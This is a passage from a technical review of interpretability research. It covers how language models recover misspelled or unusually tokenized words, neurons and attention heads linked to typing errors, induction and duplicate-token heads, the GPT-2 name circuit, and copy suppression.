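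The amount of recovery does not by itself predict how much accuracy a model loses when words are entered letter by letter. Qwen2.5 7B recovered 51% to 55% of the tokens, and Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56% to 71%. Yet letter-by-letter input lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points and the Llama model's by more than 30. Within a single family of models, stronger recovery in the early layers was associated with smaller losses.

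Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that the vector at a word's last token quickly loses information about which tokens made up the word. For example, Llama 2 7B receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means "north" or "east", so information about them is of little use in later layers once the model has recognised the word.

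### Scrambled letters

People can often read words with scrambled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place, an effect known as typoglycemia. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters that had their own token, and scrambled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the inner letters. With half scrambled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also replaced some, all or none of the surrounding words with underscores to vary the context.

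Their measure, the Semantic Reconstruction Score or SemRecScore, compares the scrambled word with the original at each layer ℓ:

SemRecScore(ℓ) = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

In this formula, x_o is the vector at the original word's single token and x_s is the vector at the scrambled word's last piece, both at layer ℓ. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

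At the start of the network, the vectors of a scrambled word and its original were unrelated. By the last layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled had almost the same vector as the originals, while fully scrambled words reached a similarity of only about 0.5. Those words were probably less than half recovered, because Busigin and Pinter, using nearly the same measure in Llama 2 7B, found an average similarity of 0.43 between a split word and a different word that merely shared one of its pieces. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores of heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models reinterpret such strings as unrelated words.

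Context made little difference to the scores, which were almost the same with full and partial context and dropped only slightly when the researchers masked every surrounding word. This was true even of fully scrambled words, for which human readers would rely more on context. The result may not hold for short words, though, because a ten-letter word gives a model many letters to work with.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the last piece of a word attended to the pieces of its own word. This attention increased with scrambling, though some of the increase could arise because scrambled words have more pieces to attend to. A few heads accounted for much of this attention at every level of scrambling, and the researchers describe them as specialised for word form. They did not ablate these heads, so their results don't show that the model needs them. However, in the chat version of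 Llama 3.2 1B, two of them are heads 2 and 3 of the first layer. If the two studies number heads in the same way, head 3 is the merging head that the blog post's author ablated.

### Isolated words and words in sentences

Other experiments also show that the model rebuilds a word mainly from the word's own letters. Kaplan and colleagues recovered only slightly fewer words when they removed the preceding text. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on isolated split words to predict from the third layer whether the model would rebuild them successfully. Given one word that the model rebuilt and one that it did not, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time, and 91% of the time for new words in Wikipedia sentences. At the third layer, a word's last piece has gathered little of the wider context, so its representation is much the same with or without a sentence around it. In deeper layers,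 the probe trained on isolated words worked less well on words in sentences.

Other components can still play a part when the misspelled word is in a sentence. *Tracing Typos in LLMs* measured the model's loss on misspelled sentences and found that several heads besides the merging head mattered, although the loss also reflects much besides spelling. Tsuji and colleagues attribute correction from the wider context mainly to typo neurons in the middle layers, after most of the merging.

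### Where rebuilding fails

Models can misread some correctly spelled words because of how the words are split into pieces. Llama 2 7B treats "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced". But after "advance" plus "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". A typing error that leaves a single letter as the last piece of a word could have the same effect.

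*TokSuite* (2025) reports that models tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors when their tokenizers keep more words whole, because one error turns a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces.

Language models have trouble with rare words, even correctly spelled ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested words that have no token of their own and could not recover 22.6% of them from any layer. Their classifier also mistook "Unitarianism" for nonsense. They added typing errors only to words with their own token, which are mostly common, so their 40% recovery rate is probably higher than the rate for misspelled rare words.

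The evidence on short words is mixed. When Yang and colleagues supplied correctly spelled words letter by letter, short tokens were generally easier to recover than long ones. Qwen2.5 7B recovered 86% of two-letter tokens and 39% of those with five or more letters. But an error in a short word affects a larger share of its letters. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled only words of more than four letters, and Wang and colleagues scrambled only words of ten or more letters, so neither experiment shows how models handle short misspellings such as "teh".

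A misspelling that is itself a word, such as "form" for "from", is usually a single familiar token, so the model has no pieces to merge and can detect the error only from context. Kaplan and colleagues used errors that split the word, so their recovery rates do not cover this case.

### Unusual splits of correctly spelled words

Splitting a correctly spelled word into unusual pieces, such as "young" into "y" and "oung", separates the effect of splitting from the effect of misspelling. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the prompts of 20 benchmarks this way. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With single letters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Finer splits can help when a task depends on spelling. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when words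 were split into single letters, compared with 66.5% normally.

Most of those benchmarks were in English, the language in which models are most robust. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces. The weakness comes partly from training, because fine-tuning on English text with varied splits also made the models more robust in other languages.

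A model can recognise a word and still continue the text badly. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests, produced garbled text after letter-by-letter input. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Yet when asked to repeat an unusually split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model seems to recognise the words but imitate the apparent style of the text, including its errors.

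To check whether the models took the splits for spelling errors, the researchers showed them a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces and a real misspelling of the same word, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. So Llama 3.1 8B can usually identify a word from its pieces but can barely tell whether it was misspelled.

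## How models register typing errors and doubled words

A model can recover the intended word without registering that the writer misspelled it. To register the error, the model has to compute something on the misspelled word that it does not compute on the correct one, and this difference must come from the error itself, not only from the new tokens the error produces.

### How far the effect of an error extends

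In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how much a typing error changes the residual stream. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, at up to four positions per prompt. They compared the vectors with and without the error at four depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

At the misspelled token, the vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average (a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.56), depending on the model and the layer, while its length hardly changed. For scale, the vectors at the end of two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is loose because every prompt ends with the same marker, which probably makes those vectors more alike.

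The effect faded quickly with distance. About ten tokens after the error, the change in angle was less than 15% of its original size, or roughly 8 degrees at most, and it kept shrinking slowly. Some fading is expected, since later tokens receive information about the error only through attention. A small average change can still matter, because a later position where the misspelled word is relevant can attend to it directly.

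The size of the turn did not depend systematically on depth. Wang and colleagues found that the representations of lightly scrambled words become almost identical to those of the originals by the last layer, but the results may differ because the two experiments used different errors. David and colleagues measured only errors that left the number of tokens unchanged. If the correct word is a single token, the misspelling must be one too, such as "firm" for "form", and the model may simply read a different word. A large angle also does not show that the model registered an error, because replacing "form" with "shape" would turn the vector as well.

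### Finding typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues began with 62,643 words and their definitions from WordNet, a lexical database. For each Gemma and Qwen model, they kept the 5,000 pairs in which the model gave the correct word the highest probability. They kept only 1,000 for each Llama model because the smallest Llama model did not yield 5,000.

The researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each token influenced the answer, and put the error in the most influential one. For the split control, they cut the text into as many tokens as the misspelled version had.

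The experiment covered ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A single inserted character reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.69 in the smallest model and to 0.96 in the largest. Some wrong answers suggest that the model read the misspelled word correctly. Asked for the word meaning "a thin porzridge", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge" instead of "gruel". In other cases the error carried over into the answer. Given a definition that mentioned "Srind" instead of "Sind", a model answered "Sringi" instead of "Sindhi".

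A few neurons were much more active on misspelled words than on either control. Many of these typo neurons are in the first fifth of the layers in the Gemma 2 models and in the last fifth in the Llama and Qwen models. All the models also have many in the middle layers.

The researchers explain this pattern using earlier work on what layers do at different depths. Early layers merge pieces into words, and late layers turn words back into tokens for output. Both tasks mainly involve the pieces of a single word, so the researchers argue that a model can correct errors at either end of the network. They attribute correction from the wider context to the middle layers. These roles are an interpretation of where the neurons are. The ablation experiments silenced typo neurons throughout the network at once, so they do not test what the neurons at each depth contribute.

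Comparing successes and failures gives some support for the role of the middle layers. For each Gemma 2 model, the researchers took 100 definitions that the model answered correctly despite the typo and 100 that it got wrong, and identified the typo neurons in each group. In all three models, the correctly answered group had more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the network.

The early layers look less helpful in the same comparison. In the 9B and 27B models, these layers contained more typo neurons when the model failed than when it succeeded. Those neurons may be responding to a word the model has misread. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish a neuron that helps correct an error from one that the error has disrupted.

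The typo neurons stayed largely the same as the number of errors grew. The researchers also tested definitions with 16 errors, far more than normal text contains, and compared the ranking of neurons with the ranking for one error. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The highest-scoring neurons responded more strongly to 16 errors than to one.

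### What typo neurons contribute

In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the typo neurons lowered accuracy on both correctly spelled and misspelled definitions, so the neurons are not specific to errors. The table gives Tsuji and colleagues' results for all ten models. With no neurons silenced, every model scored 1.00 on correctly spelled definitions.

| Model | Misspelled, intact model | Misspelled, random neurons off | Misspelled, typo neurons off | Correct, random neurons off | Correct, typo neurons off |
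|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
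| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Silencing the typo neurons reduced accuracy in every model, by 3 to 23 percentage points on misspelled definitions and by 4 to 27 on correctly spelled ones. In six of the ten models, accuracy fell more on the correctly spelled definitions.

However, that comparison exaggerates the loss on correct spelling. Accuracy there started at 1.00 and could only fall, while on misspelled input a disturbance can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In Gemma 2 9B, silencing random neurons raised accuracy on misspelled definitions from 0.93 to 0.96.

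Using the random neurons as the baseline removes most of this bias. Silencing the typo neurons in Gemma 2 2B then lowers the score by 14 points on both misspelled and correct text, and the two losses are also equal in three other models. The loss is larger on misspelled text in Gemma 2 27B, by one point, and in three of the four Qwen models. The clearest case is Qwen2.5 3B, which loses 20 points on misspelled definitions and 15 on correct ones. In the remaining two models, both Llama, the loss is larger on correct text. The typo neurons in the Qwen models may be somewhat specialised, but the researchers ran each experiment only once, and other random neurons could give slightly different baselines.

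Tsuji and colleagues suggest that typo neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure, but their result could have a simpler explanation. The method selects neurons by how much their activity differs between correct and misspelled words, while ablation removes all of their activity. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2.0 on correct words and 2.5 on misspelled ones scores only 0.5, yet setting it to zero on a correct word removes an activation of 2.0 that later layers may depend on. A more specific test would hold the neuron at 2.0 on misspelled words, which would remove only the extra response to the error.

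### Attention heads

To find typo heads, Tsuji and colleagues measured how narrowly each head focuses its attention. At position m, a head distributes its attention P over m tokens. They compared this with U, an even distribution over the same tokens:

focus = D_KL(P ‖ U) / log₂ m

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The result is 0 if the head attends equally to every token and 1 if it attends to only one. With four tokens available, a head that divides its attention equally between two of them has a focus of 0.5.

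The researchers combined these values over all the tokens in the prompts and, as with the neurons, subtracted the larger of the two control values from the value for misspelled text. A positive score should identify a head that attends more narrowly when there is an error, and a negative score one that attends more widely. In every model, the lowest score was about ten times as far from zero as the highest. The researchers concluded that heads deal with errors by attending widely across the context.

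The split control supports this conclusion less well than it supports the findings about neurons. Subtracting the larger control value works for positive scores because the misspelled text must exceed both controls, but a negative score only requires it to fall below one of them. A head with a focus of 0.7 on clean text and 0.5 on both split and misspelled text would score −0.2, although it responds only to the split. Subtracting the smaller control value would properly test for wider attention.

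The roles of individual heads in Gemma 2 9B are similarly hard to determine. The researchers examined several on the definition "not refined or processed", with the last word misspelled as "pbrocessed". A head in layer 5 connected words with related meanings, which could help the model work out the misspelled word. A head in layer 30 attended to unusual splits in both the misspelled and the correctly spelled versions. A head in layer 2 normally follows sentence boundaries, and the researchers could not tell whether it also detects errors or is only disrupted by them.

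Ablating typo heads gave mixed results across models. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the three highest-scoring typo heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 0.86 to 0.75, while ablating three random heads lowered it to 0.80. In the 27B model, however, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.67 without the 22 typo heads and to 0.33 without 22 random ones. Qwen2.5 3B depended heavily on its typo heads, with accuracy falling to 0.41 without them and 0.88 without random ones. But its accuracy on correctly spelled definitions fell almost as far, to 0.46, so these heads are not specific to errors.

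In the Llama models, silencing 1.5% of the heads left accuracy at 0.18 or below, whether the heads were typo heads or random ones. Silencing 10 random heads out of 672 damaged Llama 3.2 3B so badly that it answered one question with "bridge" followed by a long string of "and". Since removing a few heads with no known connection to repetition can make a model repeat itself, a loop that appears after an ablation is weak evidence that the removed component normally prevents loops.

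### A feature for errors in program code

A misspelled variable name can stop a program from running. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to such errors. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, and the feature comes from the smallest, which has about a million features.

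The researchers gave the model a short Python function that was supposed to add two arguments but contained a variable misspelled as "rihgt". The feature became active at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously afterwards. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to typing errors in English prose.

The feature responds to division by zero and invalid inputs in function calls as well as to misspellings. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. They did not claim that it covers all of them, and they suspected that the model has many features for different kinds of error.

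A typo in a variable name is an error because the name no longer matches its earlier definition. If the programmer had written "rihgt" everywhere, the program would run normally. Testing the feature on consistently misspelled code would show whether it responds to the mismatch or to the unusual spelling. A response to the mismatch would connect error detection to repetition, because the model would have to compare the name with its earlier occurrence.

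Steering showed that the feature also affects what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it on code without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they suppressed it on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. When they also added the marker that Python displays when it is ready for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the bug. They warn that this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

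These results go further than those for the typo neurons because changing the feature changed the model's output in ways specific to errors. However, they come from a few examples, while the neuron experiments used thousands of definitions. The researchers also report difficulty measuring how reliably a feature is active on text that matches its description.

### Components labelled for typing errors

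OpenAI had published explanations for GPT-2's neurons a year earlier, but they provide little evidence about typing errors. The project's credits mention a "pattern break neuron" discovered by Steven Bills. A typing error might activate such a neuron, but so might an unexpected word in a list. OpenAI's summary of the work does not describe a neuron that activates after a typing error.

A label would not have been conclusive. Just over 1,000 of OpenAI's 307,200 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested the explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

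Some later labels on Neuronpedia do mention typing errors. A user labelled one neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small "words spelled with spaces in between". A second user-written label lists the first token after a space inside a word, along with typos, ellipses, dashes and censored characters. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to partial or incomplete words. None of the labels has a score. Together they suggest that the neuron responds to interrupted words. If so, a misspelling would activate it mainly by breaking a word into fragments. The split control, which adds no spaces or punctuation, could test this.

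A feature from layer 9 of the same model seems to concern discussion of errors. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "spelling", "incorrectly", "corrected" and "typo", and is active on about one token in 700. It also promotes "headline" and "Clar", perhaps the beginning of "Clarification", which suggests newspaper correction notices. A correction notice can mention a misspelled name without containing a spelling mistake, so these words do not show that the feature detects errors.

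Another layer 9 feature is labelled "specific typographical errors or encoding issues in text", but there is little evidence for that label. Neuronpedia lists the feature as active on 0.000% of tokens, after rounding, and the words it promotes include "bananas", "pubs" and "Edinburgh". The feature comes from an SAE trained on the outputs of attention heads, and all twelve heads in the layer contribute to it about equally, so it doesn't help identify a head that specialises in typos.

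### Doubled and disfluent words

In "I saw the the dog", both occurrences of "the" are correctly spelled and familiar to the model, and only the repetition is wrong. The experiments on typing errors do not cover this case, since Tsuji and colleagues inserted characters into words and David and colleagues replaced letters. A neuron that responds to any kind of mistake should activate at the second "the", while one that responds to garbled pieces of words should not. Measuring the activity of known typo neurons on doubled words could show which kind they are.

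After detecting a doubled word, a model still has to predict what comes next, which depends on why the word was repeated. After a slip like "the the", the sentence should continue as it would after a single "the", probably with a noun. In "a very very good film", the repeated word adds emphasis. After "the the the the", the most likely continuation may be another "the". Doubling can also be part of the grammar, as in Indonesian, where "buku" means "book" and "buku-buku" means "books". Linguists call this reduplication.

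One way to find out how a model treats a doubled word is to examine its predictions. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. If the second "the" in "I saw the the dog" had a probability of 1 in 1,024, its surprisal would be 10 bits. High surprisal alone does not show that the model detected a repetition, because "of" in "I saw the of dog" would also have high surprisal. The prediction for the next word is more informative. A model that treats the second "the" as a slip should predict roughly the same words after "the the" as after a single "the". If it treats the double as the start of a pattern, it should give a higher probability to a third "the".

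The contrast score for typing errors could be adapted to look for neurons that respond specifically to accidental doubles. Researchers would measure each neuron's activity on accidental doubles and subtract the larger of its values on two controls: the same sentences without the extra word, and sentences with deliberate doubles such as "very very". A neuron that responds to all doubled words would score close to zero. A third control, using sentences with an unexpected word that isn't a repeat, like the one with "of", would exclude neurons that respond to any unexpected word.

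Other disfluencies need different controls. A stutter written as "st-st-stop" contains both word fragments and repetition, so it could activate neurons for either. The filler "um" is easy to recognise without context, and a feature that responds to it might not respond to other hesitations. In a false start such as "I went, I was going to the shop", the speaker abandons one phrase and begins another. To interpret this, a model has to work out which words the speaker meant to replace, even though every word is correct and only "I" is repeated.

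A layer 6 neuron in GPT-2 Small might respond to some interrupted words, such as "st-stop". Its label on Neuronpedia includes dashes and ellipses, which transcribers often use for broken-off words and pauses. Comparing its response to "st-stop" with its response to an ordinary hyphenated word such as "part-time" would help show whether it responds to the interruption or only to the punctuation.

A model may also treat disfluency as a style to continue. Zheng and colleagues found that a base model given oddly split text replied with misspelled words, and a transcript full of hesitations could similarly lead a model to predict more of them. A component that is active on "I I was, um" might therefore make another stutter more likely instead of helping the model read past the first. Amplifying the component on fluent text would help show whether it represents the speaker's style or a mistake.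 A style feature should produce stutters and fillers, while a mistake feature might lead the model to attempt a correction, or to comment on an error that isn't there, as the code feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

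## How attention heads find an earlier occurrence and copy what followed

Only attention heads can compare a token with an earlier one, so any response to a repeated word depends on them. Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier occurrence, and induction heads attend to the token that followed it. An induction head usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which passes information about each token to the next position.

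### Completing a repeated pair

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the pattern as "A B ... A", where A and B can be any two tokens. One of its example texts is the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which mentions "The Dursleys" several times. The tokenizer splits this phrase into four tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". When "urs" occurs again, the model can predict "leys" by copying the token that followed "urs" earlier.

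The copying takes two steps. At the first "leys", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds information about "urs" to the residual stream. The vector there now represents both the token "leys" and the fact that "urs" preceded it. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer computes a score for every position j up to its own position i:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

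Here x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK is a learned matrix. In an induction head, this matrix gives a high score when the token at i matches the information at j about the preceding token. The first "leys" therefore gets a high score and most of the attention. The head's other matrix, W_OV, copies the identity of the attended token, which raises the logit of "leys".

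The identity of B affects what the head copies but not where it attends. The head has no stored list of pairs, so it can complete a pair that never occurred in training. Once the model has produced B, the same process makes whatever followed B the first time more likely, so the model can reproduce a whole passage.

A one-layer transformer can't do this, because no head in an earlier layer has added information about "urs" to the vector at "leys". Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models.

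There is evidence that GPT-2 reaches the same result by a different route. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. This works because GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream.

Matching a single token is often not enough, because a common word like "the" may appear dozens of times earlier in a text with different continuations. Matching two or more tokens narrows the choice. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had tested this by replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. A previous-token head that attended only to the preceding token kept 99% of the original head's effect on the loss. An induction head restricted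 to exact one-token matches, plus the first token of the text, kept about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, so about a quarter of the head's effect came from something other than these exact matches.

An induction head that follows the rule strictly would promote a third "the" after "I saw the the". The token that followed the first "the" is the second "the" itself, and a head can attend to its own position. For the model to continue with a word like "dog", other components would have to outweigh the induction head. This is a deduction from the mechanism, and heads in a real model may behave differently on immediate repeats.

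### Measuring the match on random tokens

A model can complete "Harry" with "Potter" from memory, even if the name hasn't appeared earlier in the text, so an ordinary repeated phrase is poor evidence of copying. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. They draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The copying score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens.

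The same kind of text can identify the other heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. If a token in the second copy is at position i, its first occurrence is at i − 100 and the token after that is at i − 99. The table lists the heads they assigned to each kind, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

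| Kind of head | Where it attends from position i | Heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | i − 1 | Layer 2 head 2, layer 4 head 11 |
| Duplicate-token | i − 100 | Layer 0 head 1, layer 3 head 0 |
| Induction | i − 99 | Layer 5 head 5, layer 6 head 9 |

Of the model's 144 heads, the two previous-token heads scored highest on the previous-token measure. The duplicate-token heads were among the top three on their measure, and the induction heads were among the top five on theirs. In principle, a head that always attends 99 tokens back would also score well on the induction measure without matching any tokens. Varying the length of the random sequence would rule this out.

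Tests on random tokens can also miss a head that detects only certain repeats. Head 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small did not stand out in such tests. On ordinary text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

Larger models have many heads with high prefix-matching scores. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that in OPT-66B, heads that mattered for tasks with worked examples in the prompt generally scored higher than heads that mattered for tasks without them.

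The Llama study uses the prefix-matching score alone, on the grounds that a high score specifically indicates an induction head. However, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that attend to the right token but lower its logit. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows that a head finds the earlier occurrence, but the copying score is needed to show whether the head raises the logit of the token that followed.

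A head that scores high on both measures can also do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues examined a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current line, even when the words were different. Another head with a score of 0.85 attended from a sentence in one language to the matching next word in another. They suggest that such heads match abstract properties of tokens and that exact copying is a special case.

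### The GPT-2 name circuit

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and the researchers used this logit difference to measure the effect of every intervention.

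The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, then copied one head's output from that run into the run on the original sentence, but only along the paths from that head to a chosen later component. If the logit difference fell, the later component depended on that head for information about the names. They found a circuit of 26 heads this way.

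The circuit begins at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "went", the word after it. Both types of head pass on information about where the first "John" is. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They make the three name-mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

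The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the names were random but the positions correct, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the repeated name was correct but the positions of the two names were swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits the results well:

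logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads directly. Replacing them with outputs for a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So in this task, the duplicate-token heads supply the position of the earlier occurrence but little information about which word it was.

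In the usual account, an induction head that attends to "went" would make "went" more likely after the second "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to avoid repeating "John". Matching an earlier occurrence can therefore support copying or prevent it, depending on which components use the result.

The circuit needs both kinds of head when the model's other heads are disabled. With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Each group of heads was then removed separately. The difference fell to 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads, including the one that responds to names, to 0.97 without the four heads classed as induction heads, and to 1.31 without the two previous-token heads.

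If the model predicts "Mary" because "John" has occurred twice, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. An extra sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

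The explanation has gaps. A search found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, which means that heads outside the circuit also contribute. The researchers did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads copy positions. They also left the feed-forward layers largely unexplained, although removing all but the first made the model prefer the repeated name.

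### Features in attention outputs

When a head both copies text and translates it, a single score for the head can hide differences between the two functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, without assuming that each head is a meaningful unit. The SAEs' features can then be traced to the heads that produce them.

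In GPT-2 small, this approach revealed that one induction head specialises in long-prefix induction, which requires several preceding tokens to match, and another in short-prefix induction. An earlier study had found long-prefix behaviour in both induction heads of a two-layer model. The specialisation in GPT-2 small would matter for doubled words, since a single repeated token provides little of the match that a long-prefix head needs. The paper also discusses other SAE work that found a family of induction features, each of which represents a particular token as the next one because an earlier passage continued that way.

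Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the name circuit to check whether SAEs find the information that the heads carry. They first built a reference set of features from known properties of each sentence: the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two came first. The feature for the repeated name "John", for example, is

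u_John = E[a | repeated name is John] − E[a]

where a is a head's output and E is an average over sentences. The researchers rebuilt the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, among others, as an overall average plus three such features, one for each property. They then ran the model with the rebuilt outputs to see whether it could still do the task, and did the same with SAE features.

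Interpretable features for the task appeared both in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on sentences of this kind and in SAEs trained on general text. With some newer designs, features from SAEs trained on the task sentences were about as effective as the reference features for editing the names and their order.

These results do not show whether the heads have a general feature for "this token has occurred before". Every sentence in the task contains a repeated name, so a signal that marks any repetition would be present in all of them and would be included in the reference set's overall average, E[a]. Adding sentences with three different names, like those Wang and colleagues used for path patching, would make such a signal visible.

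### Copy suppression

Some heads make a repetition less likely. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, apparently because it is already in the text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 7 in layer 10 counteracts this by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

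The copy-suppression head responds to the model's prediction, while a duplicate-token head responds to the current token. At "and", a duplicate-token head would attend to an earlier "and". The copy-suppression head attends to "love" because earlier components have already made "love" a likely next token. Without that prediction, it would have nothing to suppress, even though "love" is in the text.

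McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the weights. They calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, that same token got the highest attention score.

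Weights alone do not show how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for on real text. The researchers therefore built a restricted version of the head. It could use only the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. They measured how far this changed the model's predictions on general web text, compared with replacing the head's direct contribution to the output with its average:

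effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_average

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's predictions and those after the change. The restricted head explained 76.9% of the effect. This is unusually strong evidence that a component mainly does one thing, because the test covered ordinary text rather than sentences chosen to show the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues had already found this head in the name circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct answer. McDougall and colleagues attribute this apparent mistake to the general mechanism, in which the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it already appears in the text. The effect is too small to change the model's top prediction. On repeated random tokens, the same head opposed the induction heads more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small did.

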